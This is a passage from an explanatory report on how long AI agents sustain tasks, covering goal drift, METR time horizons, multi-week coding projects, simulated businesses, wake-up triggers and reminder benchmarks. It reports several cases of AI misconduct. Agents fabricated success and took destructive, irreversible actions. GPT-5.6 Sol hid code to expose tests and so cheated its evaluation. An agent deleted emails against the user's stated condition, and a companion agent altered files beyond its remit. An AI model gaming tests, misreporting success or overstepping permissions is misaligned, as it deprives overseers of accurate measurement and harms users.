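| Stopping too early | One test login works, and the agent reports that the job is done | The agent describes the goal correctly but misjudges its progress |
| Goal drift | The agent repairs the login page, restyles it and then restyles the other pages | The instruction is still in the window, and nobody has asked for anything else |

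Most of the unauthorised deletions in the inbox test were due to forgetting, because the summary had dropped the user's condition. In the other cases, the condition was still in context and the agent broke it while still pursuing the goal of tidying the inbox, so these deletions were due to neither forgetting nor drift.

In 2025, Arike and colleagues tested goal drift by giving agents a goal in the opening instructions and then exposing them to pressure towards competing objectives. Their best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree. They also linked drift to the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in the context as it became longer.

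At 2,300 tokens a step, 100,000 tokens is only about 43 steps, and the models are now several generations old. The design also combines drift with competing demands, so an agent that gives in after the tenth request may have changed its goal gradually or may just have found that request more persuasive. Serval notes that the study measured drift over whole episodes, so it is hard to see where a change began. A cleaner test would leave out the rival objective, keep the original instruction in context and score every step.

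The link with pattern-matching suggests how drift could arise without outside pressure. After an agent has restyled three pages, most of its recent history is about page design, so restyling a fourth is a natural continuation. Self-conditioning would then affect which work the agent chooses as well as the errors it makes. This extension of the running-total experiment is plausible, but the experiment tested arithmetic, and the model's goal never changed.

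Restating the goal regularly is an obvious remedy, though the form of the reminder may matter. In Serval's ledger task, the exact count kept the model on track. But when all the rules were repeated before every record, the model made a mistake recognising duplicate records within 25 steps in all eight runs. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the count itself fail in all 20 runs. Larger models may cope better, but these results are a reason to keep reminders short and specific.

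Stopping too early probably does more damage in current practice than goal drift. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long command-line tasks and found that the main difficulties included preserving progress and finishing partial solutions, alongside reasoning about the next step. *Locating Hidden Failures* found a recurring group of agents that fabricated success. An evaluator that reads only the final message would count such runs as finished. Some runs also passed the official scoring even though the agents had taken irreversible, destructive actions.

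### What training on long tasks adds

Developers can also train a model to keep working. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion weights to reproduce research papers, which can take about 12 hours. They collected thousands of successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces, each starting with the task and the paper to be reproduced. The model learned to choose Claude's next action from a partial history, much as an agent must after the harness cuts its context.

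They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task itself and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A full attempt takes too long to repeat thousands of times, so they set a short time limit in the first stage and longer ones in later stages.

| Model | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Before training on long runs | 38.6 |
| After training on split runs | 55.9 |
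| After reinforcement learning (KLong) | 62.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger open model | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the source of the runs | 69.8 |

Training on the split runs also raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733, so the higher score may come partly from working longer and partly from better decisions at each turn. The harness also helped, because Liu and colleagues disabled the command for ending the task during the early part of a run. This directly addresses stopping too early and requires no change to the weights.

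The gains carried over to other benchmarks, including software repair and machine-learning competitions. All of these benchmarks have fixed goals. The split training runs also kept the task description in context at all times, so the model was not trained to recover a goal that was no longer there.

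## How long have AI agents kept working towards one goal?

A harness can keep calling a model for months, so an agent's running time is a poor measure of what it can finish. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a person. METR's standard tasks in early 2026 took people at most 30 hours, so evidence about weeks of work has to come from individual projects.

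### What a time horizon counts

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR obtains the figures. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses estimates. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula, which METR (2026) gives in an analysis of its own statistics, can be written as

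S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

S(t) and T₅₀ mean the same as in Ord's formulas, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is T₅₀ × 4^(−1/β). Because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, an agent's failures on one-minute tasks can change both its 50% and 80% horizons.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and often write code in one go. METR also doesn't count a string of separate jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the 89 Terminal Bench problems that GPT-5.4 attempted in a single session are likewise separate tasks. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each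 repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people METR timed had no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. In the login example, a time horizon would help the company estimate whether the agent could repair a fault that takes a newcomer four hours, but not whether it would renew a certificate in the third month.

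### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to about 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

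*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because agents had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Growth since 2024 has been faster, but how much faster depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

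METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Once an agent passes some of the hardest tasks, too few harder ones remain to show where its success rate drops. This had already made the estimate for Opus 4.6 imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, that model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few machine-learning tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

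The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

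Cheating has made newer models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. The model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating attempts. METR doesn't regard any of these values as a reliable measure of the model's ability.

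In November 2026, METR published a broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement than on coding. The models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. An agent pursuing a goal for months has to make similar judgements about what is worth doing next, and a program can rarely check them.

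### Testing the half-life model

Ord's constant-risk formula predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. His later formula, with k = 0.6, predicts about 0.15 times. The table compares both predictions with METR's values. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which recorded them when the model was released.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant risk | 80% horizon predicted by k = 0.6 | METR's 80% horizon |
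|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 21 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | At least 2 h 25 min | 3 h 6 min |

Assuming a constant risk gives an 80% horizon that is too long for all four models. For Opus 4.5, the prediction is more than three times METR's value. Ord's later formula comes closer, but its predictions are still well above METR's values for the two Opus models.

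A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if the risk of failure never changed during a task. Suppose 60% of tasks have a half-life of 18 hours, meaning the agent's chance of success halves with every 18 hours the task would take a person, and the other 40% have a half-life of 30 minutes. On tasks that take a person 28 minutes, the agent succeeds at 98% of the first kind and 52% of the second, or 80% overall. On tasks that take 4 hours 46 minutes, it succeeds at 83% of the first kind and almost none of the second, or 50% overall. These task lengths almost exactly match Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% horizons.

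METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks do differ in this way. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of tasks. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for an agent.

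METR's method of fitting the curve also widens the gap. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To test the effect, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Under constant risk, a 50% horizon of nine hours implies an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, so most of the discrepancy disappears. The table's values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 also date from before March 2026, when METR corrected an error that had made all the curves slightly too flat.

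Short tasks may be a poor guide for another reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lie near the top of this range, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot.

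The comparison is good evidence that no single half-life fits all tasks. The 80% value is often more useful to someone assigning a job, though an agent still fails one job in five at that level.

### Coding projects that lasted for days or weeks

Agents have worked on single coding projects for much longer than any of METR's standard tasks. Most accounts come from the companies that sell the models or tools, and nobody repeated the projects under controlled conditions. For example, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude had worked for more than 30 hours without human intervention to build an application like the messaging service Slack.

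In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a larger project at the company. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could compile a working version of the Linux kernel.

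The harness was a loop that started a new session whenever the previous one ended. Each agent reserved a task by writing a small file, worked on it and merged its changes into a shared code repository. Sixteen agents working around the clock for two weeks would total about 5,400 hours, so the average session lasted less than three hours. The project continued from one session to the next through the repository, the tests and the standing instructions.

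The agents wrote the compiler, while Carlini repeatedly improved their working conditions. At first they made little progress on compiling Linux, because all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. He then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to the new one, so the agents could find different bugs in parallel. He also shortened the tests' output to save context and added a fast test option, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running tests. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux and produced slow code. By the end, new features often broke existing ones.

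Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents at once. Its post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes agents that worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. In a second project, agents spent over three weeks moving part of Cursor's product from one programming framework to another, adding about 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The company said its experiments used trillions of tokens in total.

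Agents with equal status coordinated badly. They held on to shared files for too long, so 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three. With no agent in charge, they also avoided difficult work. Cursor then separated planners, which explored the code and created tasks, from workers, which each completed one task. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh, which Cursor found was still necessary to counter drift. The amount of code is a poor measure of success. Developers who downloaded the browser soon found that it didn't compile, and Cursor had to repair it. The framework change still needed careful human review.

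Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, took 11 days in July 2026. One engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows. A port is a demanding test of consistency because thousands of parts must still work together at the end. Unlike most projects, though, a port has an original program that shows what the new one should do.

Existing test suites and a working product gave the compiler and the framework change similar outside standards. Agents could return to these standards after making a bad decision or losing an explanation. The company's login system will have tests too, but they won't show whether to replace an unreliable supplier or how much inconvenience customers will tolerate.

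### A simulated business and a long game

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a business as conditions keep changing. Agents started with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. A single run could exceed 20 million tokens.

Every model failed badly in some runs. Agents forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, and then rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The breakdowns had no clear relation to when the context window filled up, so a bigger window would probably not have prevented most of them. A false belief about a delivery can persist just as the wrong number in Serval's ledger did.

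A later version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full simulated year and scores agents by their final bank balance. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged $574, barely more than its starting money, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so even the successful agents kept the business going but did not run it especially well. The agents also don't have to wait in real time, because they can move the simulation to the next day themselves.

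Computer games provided some of the first public examples of very long runs. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon on a public video stream and often got stuck in one area for many hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, after about 813 hours. An independent developer built its harness, which gave it information from the game's memory and separate agents for finding routes and solving puzzles. He changed the harness during the run, and a second run with the improved version took about 406 hours. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 noted that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of forming new plans.

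### Where people still step in

AI agents appear less capable in work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The company's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Human time for the task | Unaided success in March 2026 | Unaided success in October 2026 |
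|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The share of longer tasks that agents completed unaided rose more than two-and-a-half-fold in seven months, but only to about a third. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running models efficiently. Watching over the login system is probably more like monitoring a training run, while repairing it may be closer to the coding work.

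In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that time horizons greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons he compares these with are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of that gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times as fast. However, the longer horizons were projected from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR for the same models. Naam's argument that tidy benchmarks overstate agents' abilities is convincing, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

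Research with no agreed answer is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, but the agents kept working to the end, so they clearly didn't fail for lack of endurance.

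AI can speed up a long project without sustaining it alone. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still controlled the research and mostly used the models as assistants. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

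### How much comes from the model, and how much from the harness?

How long an agent runs depends almost entirely on the harness. A loop of a few lines could have kept restarting a much weaker model for two weeks, but the result would have been different. Carlini used the compiler project to test several generations of Claude. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile big real programs, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could.

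Comparisons that use the same harness show how much the model matters. Gemini 3 Pro ended the simulated vending year with more than nine times as much money as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cursor found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop earlier and take shortcuts. This was Cursor's impression from its own projects, and it published no success rates for either model.

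The harness can also make a large difference when the model stays the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, obtained that score with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. In the foundation's standard harness, the same model scored 62.7%. The searchable log in PRO-LONG also raised GPT-5.5's score considerably on the benchmark's public games. The games in both comparisons take far less than a month, but they require an agent to build on what it learned earlier.

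METR's horizons fall between these two kinds of comparison. METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, because a poorly matched harness would understate what the model can do. This is a sensible way to measure an agent's ability, but some of the growth in horizons may come from better harnesses.

Even testing every combination of old and new models and harnesses may not settle how much of an improvement came from each. Suppose an old model in an old harness succeeds at 10% of long tasks. A new harness alone raises this to 20%, a new model alone raises it to 30%, and the two together raise it to 70%. If a developer changes the model first, the new model raises success from 10% to 30%, which is one-third of the total gain. If the developer changes the harness first, the new model then raises success from 20% to 70%, which is five-sixths of the total gain.

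How much context management helps can depend on the model. ACON's compression helped Claude but not the other two models tested. Clearing the context, as Anthropic did, compensated for a weakness in Sonnet 4.5 that Opus 4.5 largely didn't have.

Human help makes it even harder to tell what the system achieved on its own. When Carlini's agents all got stuck on the same bug, he solved the problem by changing how the tests worked. His change then became part of the harness, so a later comparison would count it as software rather than human help. To measure how long a system can sustain a project on its own, an experiment would have to fix the harness before the work begins and record every later intervention. None of the long coding projects did this.

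## What starts an agent when nobody prompts it, and does it act at the right time?

In the long coding projects, loops kept the agents busy by starting a new session as soon as the last one ended. An agent that looks after a login system for three months, however, has nothing to do most of the time. Something has to start it when logins fail or a certificate is about to expire, and the agent then has to recognise what is due.

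### What happens between runs

So-called always-on agents generate no tokens between runs, and Anthropic notes that such an agent "is not actually 'always on'". Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for its agent-hosting platform, describes a dormant agent as using no computing time and existing only as a name with stored data. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, the platform runs about 100 at any moment.

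Suppose customers can't log in at ten past three in the morning. Anthropic's and Cloudflare's descriptions together give this cycle:

1. **Event.** A monitoring service detects the failures and sends a message to a web address that belongs to the agent.
2. **Inbox.** A small program writes the message to a durable list, usually a database table.
3. **Wake.** A background program reads the list and starts a run.
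4. **Load.** The platform loads the agent's stored data, and the harness builds a prompt from the standing instructions, the agent's notes and the event.
5. **Act.** The harness calls the model in the usual loop, and the agent reads logs and attempts a repair.
6. **Save.** The system stores a record of what happened.
7. **Sleep.** On Cloudflare's platform, the agent goes dormant after about two minutes without activity.

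Without the inbox, the monitoring service would call the agent directly, so two events that arrive together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox also records each event's status and can discard duplicates, for example if the monitoring service sends the same alarm five times.

Whether a reminder survives the dormant period depends on where the software keeps it. On Cloudflare's platform, database records and stored schedules survive, but variables in memory, unfinished web requests and ordinary in-program timers do not. An agent could therefore have an accurate note that a certificate expires on the 14th and still do nothing that day, because the timer that should have woken it disappeared on the 2nd.

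The platform can also shut an agent down mid-task, for example when a developer installs a new version. Cloudflare lets developers save progress at chosen points, so a recovery function can continue from there the next time the agent wakes. For jobs that take hours or days, such as a six-hour test of the login system, Cloudflare recommends starting the job, letting the agent go dormant and waking it when the job finishes.

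### Messages, events and timers

| Trigger | Example in the login job | What determines the moment |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | An employee asks why logins are slow | The employee |
| Outside event | The monitoring service reports failed logins | The fault, if a developer has connected the service |
| Developer's timer | The agent checks all certificates at nine every morning | The developer |
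| Self-scheduled wake-up | On the 1st, the agent asks the harness to call it on the 10th about a certificate | The model, in an earlier run |

An outside event can start a run within seconds, but only if somebody has connected its source to the agent. A timer also covers sources that send no messages, but it adds a delay. With a check every 30 minutes, a fault that occurs at a random moment goes unnoticed for 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. Checking twice as often halves the delay and doubles the number of runs, most of which find nothing. Cloudflare's example project-management agent runs a deadline check every day and a progress update every half hour, so timers wake it 49 times a day whether or not anything has changed.

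In that example, the developer's code sets both timers. A developer can also give the model a scheduling tool. The model outputs a request such as "call me on the 10th at nine about the certificate", and the harness stores it and puts it into a new prompt at that time. This lets the agent choose times that the developer couldn't have known in advance, but something must already have started the run in which the model makes the request.

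Self-scheduling is fragile if each run has to schedule the next one, because one missed scheduling step stops all later runs. If an agent checks the login system once a day and schedules the next check 99% of the time, the daily checks have only a 40% chance of lasting 90 days. A fixed daily timer would start the agent again within a day.

Stored alarms can also become outdated. Ding and colleagues list trigger conditions, along with memories, permissions and open commitments, as records that an always-on agent carries from one task to the next. All of these records need rules for when to revise or revoke them. If the company replaces its certificate early, the alarm for the 10th should be cancelled or changed, or the agent may renew a certificate that no longer matters.

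*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) divides triggers slightly differently, into users' requests, external events and an agent's own review of what might be useful. It calls the last kind "agent-triggered". The term refers to what prompts the search for work, but in a deployed system a timer or a rule about idle time still has to start the computation.

### Where code ends and the model's choice begins

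A timer sets when the model runs but may not set what it does. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines this division between timing and action in the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects. Four were companions, designed as friends, partners or characters, four were assistants for practical tasks, one served both purposes, and three were reusable components.

They found a common structure in which code gives the model a chance to act and the model chooses what to do with it. The projects differed in whether the code or the model made the final decision about sending the user an unrequested message.

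| System | Reason for contacting the user | What can stop the message |
|---|---|---|
| Miru, a companion | A long silence or an unanswered message | Code checks whether the user has recently been active |
| Sentient, an assistant | A suggestion that the model considers worth sending | Code holds back notifications during quiet hours |
| GAIA, an assistant | An explicit reminder or a tracked task | The prompt tells a mistakenly started run to stop silently, but no code enforces this |
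| dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on | A set period without a message from the user | The model must output a specific marker, or the software sends whatever it wrote |

The cause of an unwanted message therefore depends on the system. In Miru or Sentient, the developer's checks didn't cover a situation. In GAIA, the model didn't follow its instructions. dylan-heartbeat sends messages by default, so it may be working as designed.

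The same choice arises in the login job if the company doesn't want its engineers woken for minor faults. An instruction in the prompt lets the model judge which faults are minor, but the agent may lose or ignore it, as in the inbox test. A program that blocks calls between midnight and six always applies, even when every customer is locked out. The company could combine the two by letting the model judge how serious a fault is and using code to limit how often the agent can call.

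Agents differ in how firmly they enforce a user's refusal. When a user declines a game, the code of the companion N.E.K.O lengthens the wait before the next invitation. In the assistant Leon, a model first judges whether the reply was a refusal, and if it was, the system makes similar suggestions less often. The model could mistake "Maybe later" for a refusal, or fail to recognize it as one. GAIA relies on a prompt instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, so the refusal holds only while the model follows that instruction.

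Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. One had mentioned in passing to her agent that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, the agent searched the school's website. She said that she had programmed the wake-up but that the agent had decided what to do with it. Her account fits the division found in the code. But an open-ended prompt and the old remark in the agent's history could together have produced the search, so her account doesn't show that the agent had planned it beforehand.

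Another participant gave her agent read-only access after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Feng and colleagues found that enforced limits tended to follow such breakdowns. They chose the twelve projects for comparison, left out commercial products and read the code without running it, so the study shows which designs exist but not how common each one is.

### A simulated week of errands

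Once a trigger has started a run, the agent still has to recognize that it is time to do something it meant to do. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a board-game test of it for language models.

The test covers a simulated week in 80 steps. At each step, the model reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue. It can also choose up to eight actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. The 81 scored tasks include sending an email at 11:50, taking an antibiotic at breakfast and bringing a pickup code when the light on a parcel locker comes on. Some tasks become due a day or more after the model receives them. During the week, eleven updates cancel, replace or reschedule tasks.

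The scenes don't give the time, so the model has to check a clock. It can also check ten other channels, including email, a bank balance and the status of a library reservation. Fifteen tasks become due when one of these other channels changes, and nothing in the scene reveals the change.

Liu and Gabriel score the week with a measure called F1, which penalises both missed and false actions:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed)

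Suppose three tasks are due at one step: sending a budget note, joining a call that has moved, and checking in with a manager.

| What the agent does | Correct | False | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the note and joins the call | 2 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Sends the note and does something irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| Picks eight actions, including all three | 3 | 5 | 0 | 55% |

The benchmark adds up the whole week's counts before applying the formula. A week with only the first two rows would have three correct, one false and three missed actions, for a score of 60%.

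Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. One setup added a to-do list of up to five items, which the model rewrote at every step. Others added a heartbeat every 30 or 60 simulated minutes, either automatically or if the model chose to switch it on. In most systems a heartbeat wakes the model, but PM-Bench already calls the model at every step, so its heartbeat only suggests channels that might be worth checking. In another setup, three sub-agents proposed checks and actions to a coordinator.

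| Setup | Average F1 | False actions, all eight models | Queries, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Heartbeat chosen by the agent | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
| Automatic heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| Automatic heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
| Sub-agents with a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |

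The two remaining setups reused the sub-agents' evidence and replaced the coordinator with a majority or unanimous vote. They scored 37.2% and 35.3%.

With automatic reminders, or heartbeats, every 30 minutes, the models completed 60.4% of the tasks that required checking the clock, compared with 46.4% without heartbeats. But each model also took about 61 false actions during the week, compared with 22 when the agent controlled the heartbeat. A model may treat a reminder to check as a hint that something is due.

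Tasks that depended on channels other than the clock were by far the hardest. No setup completed more than 16.7% of them, and the best single-agent setup completed 15.8% (19 of 120 attempts across the eight models). Completion rates for individual channels were sometimes higher, up to 33.3% for a reservation waiting list under majority voting. In one run, GPT-5.4 did not act when a library reservation became available because it never checked that channel.

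Models working alone made only about 13 queries each in 80 steps. With the sub-agents, each model made about 208, but the extra information evidently didn't lead to the right actions. The system completed only 5.0% of the tasks that depended on channels other than the clock, and it did worse than the models working alone on tasks whose cues were in plain view.

An event inbox would avoid part of this difficulty, because a change in the reservation could start a run and appear in the prompt. But it wouldn't help with sources that nobody had connected to it. On the login job, an agent might need to check a supplier's website for news of a shutdown, and a general instruction to "keep logins working" doesn't mention the website.

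### What the PM-Bench averages hide

In the tables of *PM-Bench*, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with the agent-chosen heartbeat, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without any help. The abstract understates the best score, giving it as 65.1% and attributing it to an agent using GPT-5.4. According to the tables, 65.1% is the average of all eight models with the agent-chosen heartbeat.

The advantage of the agent-chosen heartbeat also depends heavily on one model. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the eight, rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Excluding that model, the average gain falls from 5.1 points to about 1.5, and the to-do list scores slightly higher than the heartbeat, at 65.0% to 64.1%. Three of the eight models did worse with the heartbeat than without it.

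Each model ran through the week only once in each setup, so chance could account for some of these differences. The numbers are especially small for tasks that carried over between days. Their completion rate was 50.0% with the agent-chosen heartbeat and 44.6% with the model alone, a difference of three tasks out of 56.

All the results come from the same simulated week. Liu and Gabriel checked that an agent that monitored every necessary channel could complete all the tasks on time, so a perfect score is possible. But they didn't test people on it, so there's no human score to compare with GPT-5.4's 79.1%. The ranking of the leading setups is a weaker finding than the many false actions with automatic heartbeats and the low scores on hidden channels.

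### Remembering without a question

PM-Bench gives the agent explicit tasks, but people often mention something important without making it a task. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations in which a user might say that their cello is in the boot of a taxi, discuss other things and then announce that they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello. In a control version, the same conversation ends with a direct question about where the cello is.

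GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Its success rate for unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 96% to 44%. GPT-4o could clearly still find the information, but it often failed to connect the arrival with the cello without a question to prompt it.

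One group of tasks supports this explanation. In that group, the final message naturally repeated words from an earlier rule, and performance stayed at about 90% even at 100,000 tokens. In most other groups, over 94% of the paired messages shared no content words.

The wording of the original remark also mattered. Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request for a warning to some conversations, without saying when the warning would be needed. On tasks about the location or condition of things, this raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 57.4% to 100%. At a length of 40,000 tokens, the request raised the rate from 31.5% to 80.6%, but the rate fell to 40.7% if the user's last message also contained an unrelated request. A company would therefore do better to ask its agent for a reminder about the certificate than just to mention the expiry date, though the agent might still miss the date while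 answering another question.

Stronger reasoning helps a model give necessary reminders, but it can also make the model warn too often. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave 98.2% of the necessary reminders in the standard conversations and 92.6% at 40,000 tokens. When the user had already dealt with the problem, however, it correctly stayed silent only 43.9% of the time in the standard conversations. GPT-4o stayed silent in 82.7% of those cases but gave only 62.9% of the necessary reminders. These cases were difficult because a risk had recently existed, so GPT-5.2 wouldn't give needless warnings this often in ordinary conversations. PM-Bench's automatic heartbeats similarly led to more timely actions but also more false ones.

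External memory doesn't automatically solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% overall when it read the whole conversation, while three systems that searched stored records for text similar to the latest message scored between 41.4% and 53.2%. Such a search can miss a relevant record, since a message like "I've arrived" doesn't resemble a remark about a cello. A simplified version of Letta, which keeps important facts in every prompt, scored 62.3%, but only a few facts can be kept there permanently.

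Models are also less likely to give a reminder if they have to do hard work in between. Zhang and colleagues inserted competition mathematics problems before the final message and kept the model's full reasoning in the history. Qwen3-235B-Thinking gave about 76% of the reminders after roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but about 40% after 50,000. Among attempts with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it gave 47.1% of the reminders after solving the problem and 37.8% after failing to. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a measure of spare reasoning capacity. Another possible explanation is that failed attempts leave more confused text in the history, which makes the earlier remark harder to use.

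The conversations were mostly synthetic, and GPT-4o judged the answers, though people checked a sample of its judgements. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-Thinking are also older models, and GPT-5.2's results suggest that newer ones may decline less as conversations grow. But GPT-5.2 also gave frequent false warnings, which suggests that judging when to speak remains difficult even when memory improves.

### Should a language model decide when to act?

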